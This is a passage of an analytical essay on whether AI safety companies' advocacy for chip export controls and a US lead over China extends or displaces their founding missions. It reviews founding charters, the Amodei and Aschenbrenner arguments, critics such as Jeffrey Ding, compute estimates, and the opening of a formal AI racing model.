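# AI safety organisations and geopolitical advocacy: reasons, motives, and effects on credibility and mission

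## What these organisations were founded to do and what they now ask of governments

AI safety organisations are companies and non-profits that try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either through misuse or through loss of human control. Several now also campaign on foreign and defence policy, including which computer chips American firms may sell to China, how far ahead of China the United States should stay, and what armed forces and intelligence agencies may do with AI. Observers disagree about whether this campaigning is part of their original mission or a new one, and the answer depends a good deal on what the organisations promised when they were founded.

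The three companies that matter most here are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). All are safety-focused developers, meaning companies that build advanced AI and give making it safe as a founding purpose. There are also non-profit groups that do research, advise officials and fund other organisations. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with roots in the US Air Force, helped to shape the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, which is now called Coefficient Giving and is also Transformer's main funder. CSET and RAND worked on security from the beginning, so their work on chips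 and China fits their original purpose. The question of whether an organisation has drifted from its mission applies more to the funder, and most of all to the developers.

### The founding texts

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) gave its goal as developing AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", with no need to earn a financial return. A small edit to that announcement has since removed the only reference to safety from its passage on distributing AI. OpenAI's web page now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a copy posted the same day for the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, has "as is possible safely", as does MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

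OpenAI set out its aims more fully in its 2018 Charter. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It promised to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Because it worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, it also committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

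The Charter names no country, and the clause leaves open whether a Chinese laboratory with good safety practices would qualify for help. Someone who thinks that no project under an authoritarian government can be value-aligned could accept the clause and still support racing China as hard as possible. A second tension in the Charter is that OpenAI held it had to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

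OpenAI repeated the promise to give way to a rival in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), alongside a cap on investors' returns, as a way of keeping the company's incentives straight. The promise is missing from the company's April 2026 statement, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In that statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) does expect periods when OpenAI must work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before going further. This keeps the idea of pausing but drops the trigger.

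OpenAI reworded the mission in its tax filings six times in nine years (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*), and the filing for 2024 is the first without "safe" or "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University scholar of non-profit accountability who first noticed this, takes it as a signal that profit now ranks above safety. The change is weak evidence for that, because the new wording is nearly the same as the mission sentence in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which also left the word out and dealt with safety in the lines that followed. Ebrahim makes a narrower and stronger argument that if the missions of both the foundation and the company leave safety out, outsiders will find it hard to hold the boards to account for it.

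Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that Anthropic says has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with public benefit. Willison (2026) published the purpose clause from its incorporation papers. In 2021 the purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; in later versions, the phrase is "for the long term benefit of humanity". *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, describes the company's mission as seeing humanity through the transition to transformative AI "safely and beneficially".

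*Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the text to measure Anthropic against. It explains that the company exists because the most serious safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, so somebody who cares about safety has to build and study them. It also treats races between countries as a danger, warning that rapid progress might set off competitive races that lead "corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems", possibly with catastrophic results.

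The essay also bears on drift, because it set out three scenarios for how hard the technical problem would turn out to be. In the optimistic one, existing methods largely suffice, the remaining dangers include shifts in international power, and Anthropic "may also pivot" towards helping policymakers with such structural risks. In the intermediate one, its main job is to find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems. In the pessimistic one, its job is to sound the alarm and help to stop dangerous development. Anthropic's plans therefore included work on the balance of power by 2023, but tied it to the scenario in which the technical problem proved easy. Anthropic does not describe the present that way, and its current policy page still lists loss of control of AI systems among the most serious risks. The essay doesn't forbid geopolitical work in the harder scenarios, and its warning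 about races between nations applies to all three, but a reader in 2023 would not have guessed how large that work would become.

DeepMind, which started in 2010 and was bought by Google in January 2014, left no founding document as specific as OpenAI's Charter, so there is less to measure it against. Google DeepMind today describes its work as building AI "safely and responsibly". The nearest thing to a binding promise was an ethics board, and DeepMind refused for years to say who sat on it or what it discussed, according to a Guardian article that the Oxford Martin School reposted.

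OpenAI also made geopolitical arguments in its early years. In April 2018, the month it published its Charter, its strategy director Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to a congressional subcommittee that getting ethics, workforce issues and the measurement of AI right would help the US to remain "a globally competitive place to invent and apply AI" (Clark, 2018). Sam Altman had been blunter in 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. He told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

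### How export controls work

Much of the new advocacy concerns export controls, the government rules on which goods, software or technology companies may sell or make available to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS publishes a rule that covers a product, a destination or a use. The rule usually requires exporters to apply for a licence, which the government can refuse, rather than banning the export outright.

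For AI, the controls cover three things, the first of which is chips. Training and running a large model takes enormous computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised processors that American companies design. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to the most advanced of them. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad, and in November 2026 Commerce issued a rule to restrict this. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments, and credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters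 or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

A country that cannot buy chips can try to make them, but the machines that print the finest circuits come from a few firms in the US and allied countries. Controls on those machines and their servicing limit what China can produce for itself.

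AI models are the newest target of export controls. The US Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that an activity now needs a licence, as it has often done with makers of chips and chip equipment. On 12 June 2026 it apparently used the same power on Anthropic. The unpublished order cut off all non-US nationals, including those living in the United States, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled access to both. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the order's breadth as unprecedented. Commerce lifted the order less than three weeks later, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats this as one of several reversals. Commerce still has the power to issue such orders. A White House order of 2 June had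 invited developers to show the government their models before release, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes that "voluntary" review as resting on the threat of immediate export controls. A developer that lobbies Commerce about chips is therefore lobbying a department that can take the developer's own models off the market.

### What the developers ask for now

The new positions fall into three groups, one of which concerns trade and exports. Anthropic asks governments to strictly control advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, close loopholes, and protect against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

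Another concerns rivalry with China as such. Anthropic makes the democratic-lead argument, the claim that AI will go better if democracies stay well ahead of China in building it, and in *2028* it calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months. This differs from the broader race argument, that the two countries are racing for AI dominance, which people have used to support a wide range of policies. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI plan, in which OpenAI cited rivalry as a reason for both faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) mentions neither China nor export controls, though it does call frontier AI safety a national security issue. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI wrote the first document for an administration preoccupied with China and the second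 for the general public.

The remaining group is military and intelligence work, where the companies are suppliers as well as advocates. Anthropic sells a version of Claude to US national security customers and has a national security advisory council.

AI developers still ask governments for conventional safety measures. Anthropic and OpenAI both support state laws that require developers to report on catastrophic risks, and both want a stronger federal centre for testing models. The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* reports that Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked for a US standards body for the most advanced AI, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. The dispute is over what happens to such requests when they compete with geopolitics for attention, money and political favour.

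### What "mission drift" means

Mission drift is a shift in an organisation's effort away from its stated purpose, intended or not. The idea comes from sociologists who studied how organisations come to treat their means as ends.

Robert Michels, in *Political Parties* (1911), examined the German Social Democrats, a party that existed to transform society and needed members, funds, newspapers and paid officials to do it. The officials came to depend on the party for their income and standing, and they grew wary of anything that might put it at risk, including the radical steps it was founded to take. Robert Merton, in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, described a process he called the displacement of goals. Officials learn to follow rules because the rules serve a purpose, but over time following the rules becomes the goal, even where the purpose suffers. Philip Selznick, in *TVA and the Grass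 Roots* (1949), studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal agency that won over powerful local interests by giving established farm groups a say in its agricultural programme. The agency survived, but the farm groups steered the programme towards their own members at the expense of poorer farmers.

Michels's account suggests looking for decisions that protect an AI developer's size and position at the expense of its purpose. Merton's suggests looking for a developer that first wanted a lead over China for safety reasons and keeps pursuing it after it has stopped making anyone safer. Selznick's suggests looking for a developer that gradually adopts the priorities of its allies in the security establishment. All of this can happen without cynicism, since most of the officials Michels described believed in socialism.

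One weakness of this comparison is that "the long-term benefit of humanity" is so broad that a developer can claim almost any policy serves it. The developer could therefore change direction completely without contradicting its mission statement. A charge of drift needs to be based on more specific statements, such as OpenAI's promise to stop competing or Anthropic's 2023 account of what it would do in different scenarios.

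### Three readings

On one reading, the geopolitical positions extend the mission. If a close race would push laboratories to skip tests, and if an authoritarian state with the best AI would be a catastrophe in itself, then slowing China's progress is safety work. Anthropic sees its own record this way, and the 2023 warning about races between nations gives this interpretation some support.

On another, the positions displace the mission: staying ahead began as a means and has become the goal.

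The third reading is that they serve the business. Developers need vast sums of money, and OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. Chinese laboratories also compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for customers. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objected that the company did not discuss the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, all of which push towards going faster. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai think investors are among the intended readers of the policy writing of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Neither point proves a motive, but both explain why a statement of good intentions does little to settle the question.

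Support for chip controls does not reveal an organisation's motive, because the controls may allow more time for safety work, and they also preserve a national lead and hold back competitors. The useful evidence comes from situations where those aims conflict.

| Situation | If the positions extend the mission | If they have displaced it | If they serve the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| A position costs revenue or contracts | The company keeps it and can name the safety gain | The company keeps it where the national lead or its standing in Washington depends on it | The company softens it, unless a larger gain is in sight |
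| Staying ahead would mean cutting safety tests | Tests come first | The lead comes first | The release date comes first |
| Evidence mounts that controls make racing worse | The company changes its request | The request stays and the reasons change | The request follows the effect on competitors |
| A proposed rule would bind the company itself | The company pushes for it as hard as for rules aimed at China | The rule slides down the agenda | The company backs it mainly where rivals would find it harder to meet |

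The first row describes the kind of evidence that students of lobbying look for, an action that loses an organisation money, allies or access and so reveals more about its motives than words do. Motives can be hard to infer even from such actions. When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the US military unfettered use of its models, the government labelled it a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Yet Desmarais reported that some ChatGPT users switched to Claude in protest after OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War. More than one reading can also be true, whether of different people in one company or of the same company in different years.

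## The argument that democracies must lead in AI, and its critics

Anthropic's call for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China comes from an argument that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made in public since 2024. It has five premises:

1. Transformative AI is near. Within a few years there will probably be systems that outperform almost all people at almost everything.
2. It brings decisive power. A state with such systems could overpower a state without them, and an authoritarian government could use them to make its rule permanent.
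3. The leading states set the rules. Whoever builds the most capable systems will shape the norms under which everyone else uses them.
4. Compute is the bottleneck. China has the researchers, the data and the electricity, but too few advanced chips.
5. Controls on compute work. The US and its allies can keep enough chips and chipmaking machines out of Chinese hands to hold Chinese developers back.

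Anthropic concludes that democracies should tighten the controls now, while they are ahead. The argument needs all five premises. For example, if transformative AI were thirty years away, China would have time to build its own chip industry, and the controls might do little except encourage it to do so. Anthropic also argues that a close race would weaken safety precautions. This is a separate reason for wanting a lead, and it has its own critics.

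### From the "entente" to the coalition

Amodei first set out the strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mostly about other subjects, such as what AI could do for medicine and for poor countries. He was less hopeful about politics, because AI improves propaganda and surveillance, and he saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy by default. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", a name from a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries found it better to stop competing and accept the deal. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant,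 but he warned that it would be very difficult to achieve.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a more alarming version four months earlier. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with the technological edge of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thought such a lead might even let a country disarm a nuclear power. Like Amodei, he wanted an alliance of democracies to get ahead and then offer other countries a bargain modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation regime.

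The two differed over compute. Aschenbrenner thought China could already make good enough chips, using a process similar to the one used for Nvidia's 2020 processors. He expected electricity to be the main limit on the largest data centres, and China builds power plants much faster than the US. He worried most that Chinese spies would steal algorithms and finished models from poorly guarded American laboratories. If he was right, securing the laboratories matters more than controlling chips. Dubach's retrospective, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

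In his next essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that chip controls had not failed. People had questioned them because new models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best American ones at lower cost. Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, and said DeepSeek's savings were in line with that trend. Companies spend such savings on training better models, so greater efficiency doesn't reduce the demand for chips.

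He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get those chips, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it could not, only the US and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. They might then make their lead last, because AI systems can help build better ones.

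Three months earlier Amodei had put less weight on that last step. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that the effect of AI improving itself would be smaller than readers might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit what AI could do. By May 2026 the idea was central to Anthropic's argument in *2028* that an advantage in compute becomes an advantage in algorithms, and then a durable lead in AI.

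Amodei's DeepSeek essay also reduced the offer to share AI's benefits to a footnote, where he explained that the controls were meant to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it progress in science and medicine. He did not explain how they could do one without the other, given that military and scientific work use the same chips.

*2028* made the argument more specific. It quantified the lead and said China was close behind because of smuggled chips, chips rented in foreign data centres, and distillation. It divided the competition into four fronts: model capability, domestic adoption, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. The paper warned that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but later called the contest "in large part a race for compute".

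A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He revived the coalition of 2024 and added conditions for membership. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. As a first step, he endorsed MATCH and OVERWATCH, two of several pending bills named in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards of the kind he proposed for the US, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. He had been moving toward such conditions since his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the essay's central demand was that democracies should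 not use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

The May and June texts also differ on trade. In its paper, the company urges the Trump administration to keep promoting American AI abroad. In his essay, Amodei criticises the "common instinct" to treat AI as a tool of trade policy and spread the American technology stack around the world. The two positions are compatible, since a coalition that shares chips among its members is also an export market. But the company adopted the administration's programme, while Amodei treated the thinking behind it as a failure to grasp how much AI would change.

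### Where the figures come from

Anthropic says an American lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible" if the US acts against both distillation and evasion of the chip controls. That would be a large increase from the current lead, which it puts at "at least several months". It gives no source or calculation for the 12 to 24 month figure.

Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce computing power equal to 4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These numbers match those in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. McGuire multiplied the performance of each company's planned chips by the number it was likely to make. The 4% comes from a deliberately high case in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026. In McGuire's median case, with one million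 chips, the share is under 3% and falls to 1% in 2027. Anthropic therefore used the higher estimate of Huawei's output. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives similar estimates of under 4% in 2026 and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

The third figure is that if America tightens its restrictions, it will have access to roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic attributes this to "one study" without naming it. Other estimates vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compared the chips that each side would gain from 2026 production. Feith, in testimony to Congress in June 2026, used IFP figures to compare Huawei's output with American output. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counted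 the chips each country would have by the end of 2025.

| Source | What it compares | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, citing "one study" | Compute available to each side if the US tightens controls | About 11 times |
| McGuire, high case | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | About 25 times |
| Feith | US and Huawei output in 2026 | 50 to 100 times |
| IFP | Compute produced in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
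| IFP | The same, with unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | 1.2 to 6.7 times |
| CSIS | Number of AI chips in each country at the end of 2025 | About 3 times |

The CSIS ratio is low because a simple count treats weak and strong chips as equal, and CSIS notes that the gap in computing power is larger. The production ratios are high because they leave out what China has already bought, smuggled or rented. A figure of 11 for total access is plausible, but only as a forecast that depends on policy. IFP's two rows show that a decision about one type of chip could remove most of the advantage.

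### Whether transformative AI is near

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, replied to *2028* in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He pointed out that Amodei's date had moved from 2026–27 to 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has heard throughout that time that artificial general intelligence was two years away. He thinks that claiming there is only a limited window to act works like declaring a state of emergency, because it makes a policy's drawbacks look unimportant beside the deadline.

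The forecast date slipped, but by less than Ding implies. Anthropic writes that it expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which could mean 2027. In June 2026, Amodei expected it after another year or two of progress at the current rate, so his forecast had moved back by about one year since January 2025.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* made the same objection as Ding in a form that was easier to test, arguing that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence being close and that AI progress had "plateaued". The claim of a plateau was wrong. By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. AI now writes 80% of Anthropic's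 code, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, and the length of the tasks its models can reliably finish alone has been doubling about every four months, or growing roughly eightfold a year.

The failed predictions Ding recounts are therefore weak evidence against the present one. People who said "two years" in 2017 were guessing about methods that barely worked, whereas Amodei is extending a measured trend. A reader who admired Ding's book objected in the comments that he had given one sentence to the possibility of AI speeding up its own development, and the events of 2026 support that objection. Ding has a stronger case against the idea that the events that decide the competition must happen before 2028, because even if the technology arrives on schedule, it may take much longer to change the balance of power.

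### Whether it brings decisive power

Ding studies that delay. For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he examined more than ten general-purpose technologies (ones like electricity that end up being used everywhere) and found that all of them took a long time to spread. Armed forces took decades to electrify, and electricity changed their communications, transport and logistics more than their weapons. Anthropic claims that a government could put a new AI capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding traced this claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing equipment has shrunk to weeks, but he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there.

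Ding also cited a team of three engineers at OpenAI who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the environment in which the AI agents worked. He argued that if three specialists had to reorganise their work this much, a whole army or economy will need far longer to adapt.

One reply is that earlier technologies could not help with their own adoption. A factory owner in 1900 had to wait for engineers to learn how to use electric motors, while a sufficiently capable AI system could do much of the redesign itself. Some uses also need very little reorganisation. A hacking unit that gets access to a model that finds software flaws can use it the same day, and Anthropic argues that the Communist Party would have had such access if a Chinese laboratory had built something like Mythos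 first. Ding sees some validity in this argument because China's vague rules on reporting vulnerabilities might require laboratories to tell the state. He doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and notes that the Firefox work also showed many of the browser's systems to be fairly well protected. Cyber operations are therefore the strongest example of AI having rapid effects, though these effects may not be decisive.

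Ding also disputes that China would be better than the US at putting AI to use. Amodei made this claim in January 2025, and in *2028* Anthropic imagines China gaining military and economic advantages from slightly weaker models because it adopts them faster. According to Ding, Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. In a forthcoming paper he finds that China also lags well behind the US in using technology, facilities and staff efficiently across military and civilian industry. If he is right, Chinese models that nearly matched American ones would be less dangerous for the US than Anthropic suggests.

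Anthropic's position is slightly awkward because the company says that capabilities will not spread slowly, but also treats adoption as a separate contest that the country with better models could still lose. The second claim makes sense only if turning a good model into power takes time and skill, as Ding argues.

The argument that a lead confers power also depends on the leading country being able to control what it builds. Dubach lists this as one of the conditions Aschenbrenner's plans depend on. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejected the whole strategy as "fundamentally flawed" and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

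The claim about repression is harder to dismiss than the one about war. Autocrats have always needed many people to watch, inform and arrest, and those people can refuse. Anthropic argues that AI could remove this dependence, and Aschenbrenner argues that robotic police would never join a revolt. Slow adoption of AI would delay this danger but not remove it, and China already has an extensive surveillance system in Xinjiang to build on. But export controls would reduce the danger only if repression needs the most advanced models, and facial recognition and message censorship work without them.

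### Whether the leading states set the rules

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, America has a commanding lead, and democracies go on to set the norms for AI. In the other, the contest is close, and authoritarian governments go on to set them. Ding calls this a false choice and says that several other outcomes are more likely than either. Anthropic describes the scenarios as hypothetical illustrations, but the pessimistic one is close to the present. Chinese models are "only a few months behind" in it, which is roughly where Anthropic puts them today. The scenario is worse than the present because China uses its AI more widely, at home and abroad.

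Ding also sees a repeat of the mistake American officials made when they expected the internet to make countries more democratic. The internet did not liberalise China, Russia or Iran. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who think Chinese-built networks are equally unlikely to make a government repressive if it was not already. American and Chinese AI products are also mixed together. The American search company Perplexity has offered its customers a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot and a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove the censorship. A Chinese model can evidently be separated from Chinese rules, at least when its developer publishes it openly.

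This objection is stronger against concerns about Chinese AI exports than against concerns about AI as a source of hard power. A government that can coerce others does not need to persuade them to accept its norms, so much depends on whether the military claims are correct.

Some critics doubt that democracies can be trusted to lead in AI. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, called Amodei's view of international relations shockingly simplistic and objected to handing such power to the US military under its present leadership. Amodei partly answers this in his June essay, where he writes that neither governments nor companies can be fully trusted with AI and proposes making domestic safeguards a condition of joining the coalition. But the US has the leading developers and designs most of the chips, so it would be at the centre of any such coalition and nobody could refuse it membership.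 The conditions would therefore protect people only if the US adopted them voluntarily. Chip controls can take effect long before that happens, so in practice the policy may give democracies the lead even if the US never adopts the safeguards.

### Whether compute is the bottleneck

McGuire thinks that China equals or surpasses the US in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and that the American lead rests only on chips. DeepSeek has also repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, and by January 2026 Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200 chips. Chan, an analyst who testified to the House select committee on China in April 2026, agreed that Chinese laboratories are short of compute but attributed the shortage to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while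 the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, so some of the gap would remain even if Washington lifted every control.

The evidence so far counts against Aschenbrenner's prediction that China's older chipmaking process would be good enough. McGuire found that, according to Huawei's own roadmap, its new chips for 2026 have less processing power than the best one it already sells. He also cites an estimate that Huawei could have made up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but had only enough high-bandwidth memory to complete 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

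The quality of Chinese models is the difficulty for the compute premise. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that conclusion from a Stanford study in April. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* notes that DeepSeek's V4 model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on competitive coding tests, though it trailed the best closed models in general knowledge. If compute decides who leads, and the US has many times more of it, the models should be further apart.

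Anthropic's explanation is that China gets round the shortage. It points to distillation and to reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. It adds that clever algorithms can't replace chips in the long run, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) has a different explanation. Controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run, much as a manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but not cheaply or in large numbers. RAND concludes that the controls have slowed China substantially and are worth keeping. Yet its account supports *2028* less than it first appears to, because it predicts that China will have trouble serving millions of users, running large numbers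 of AI agents and selling abroad, but not that China's best model will be one or two years behind America's, the lead that Anthropic wants and considers most important.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about the effect of the November 2026 rule on chips rented abroad. If Anthropic is right, the gap between the best American and Chinese models should grow as the rule takes effect, unless distillation makes up the difference. If the gap stays at a few months, compute matters less at the frontier than Anthropic believes.

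### Whether controls on compute work

The controls on chipmaking equipment have had a clearer effect than those on chips. China's most advanced factories remain well behind those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was improving on a range of measures, but that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia.

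Finished chips are easier to move. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, and that a million might be physically difficult to smuggle. Epoch AI has since published a median estimate of 660,000 chips smuggled into China, about 3% of the world's AI compute. At the upper end of its range, smuggled chips made up most of China's AI compute by the end of 2025. Epoch stresses that this is very uncertain, but the median is already much closer to Amodei's million than to his tens of thousands. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that may also indicate the scale of smuggling. Huawei also evaded the rules by having TSMC illicitly make nearly three million AI chip dies for it in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire.

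The controls may still be useful, since smuggling is expensive and unreliable, and Chinese companies could otherwise have bought openly. Nobody can observe what Chinese AI would look like without the controls, so supporters and critics can both cite DeepSeek. But leakage on this scale undermines the idea that the existing controls were close to keeping China below the level Amodei thought necessary.

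The longest-standing objection is that controls push China to build the industry they are meant to deny it. Ding warns that they may speed up China's independent production of high-end chips and move supply chains beyond the reach of future controls. There are signs of this. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would increase its capacity from 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, with Huawei building more factories, not all of them subject to controls.

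Anthropic replies that China's main industrial programmes, including Made in China 2025, began years before the controls and have still not produced a serious rival to Nvidia. IFP likewise expects Beijing to back domestic chips whatever the US does. Recent events support them, since relaxing the controls did not persuade China to give up on self-sufficiency. In January 2026 the Trump administration opened the way for H200 sales to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power China could manufacture that year. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing told them to buy only when necessary, and by late April Nvidia had not sold one.

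Beijing's refusal has other possible explanations. McGuire had interpreted an earlier refusal as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Years of American restrictions may also have convinced Chinese officials that they could not depend on American supply, in which case the change of policy came too late to undo the damage Ding describes.

The objection applies more strongly to controls on chips than to controls on the machines that make them, because blocking chip sales gives Huawei guaranteed customers, while blocking equipment limits what Huawei can sell them. The strength of the objection also depends on when AI will matter most. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If the decisive period comes before then, withholding the chips is worth speeding up Chinese manufacturing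 somewhat. But if AI changes the balance of power over ten years or more, as Ding expects, China would have a self-sufficient chip industry for most of the period that counts.

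## Whether a national lead makes AI safer

A government could accept all five premises while caring only about power. The safety argument for chip controls adds the claim that a country with a large lead has time to be careful. Anthropic makes this claim in *2028*, arguing that if Chinese laboratories matched or nearly matched American ones, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In his newsletter ChinAI, Ding wrote that he was not convinced a large American lead would produce safer outcomes, and that researchers should examine this assumption more closely.

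### A model of the race

The claim that a lead makes AI safer predates Anthropic. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

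A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and call the gap between the best two D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety level below s − D. Winning that way is worth just under s − D to the second team, because its project would succeed with about that probability. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), the probability that the leader succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to a rival. The second team therefore holds back as long as

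s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing, so its safety level is D/e when its lead, D, is smaller than the enmity, e. Once D is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

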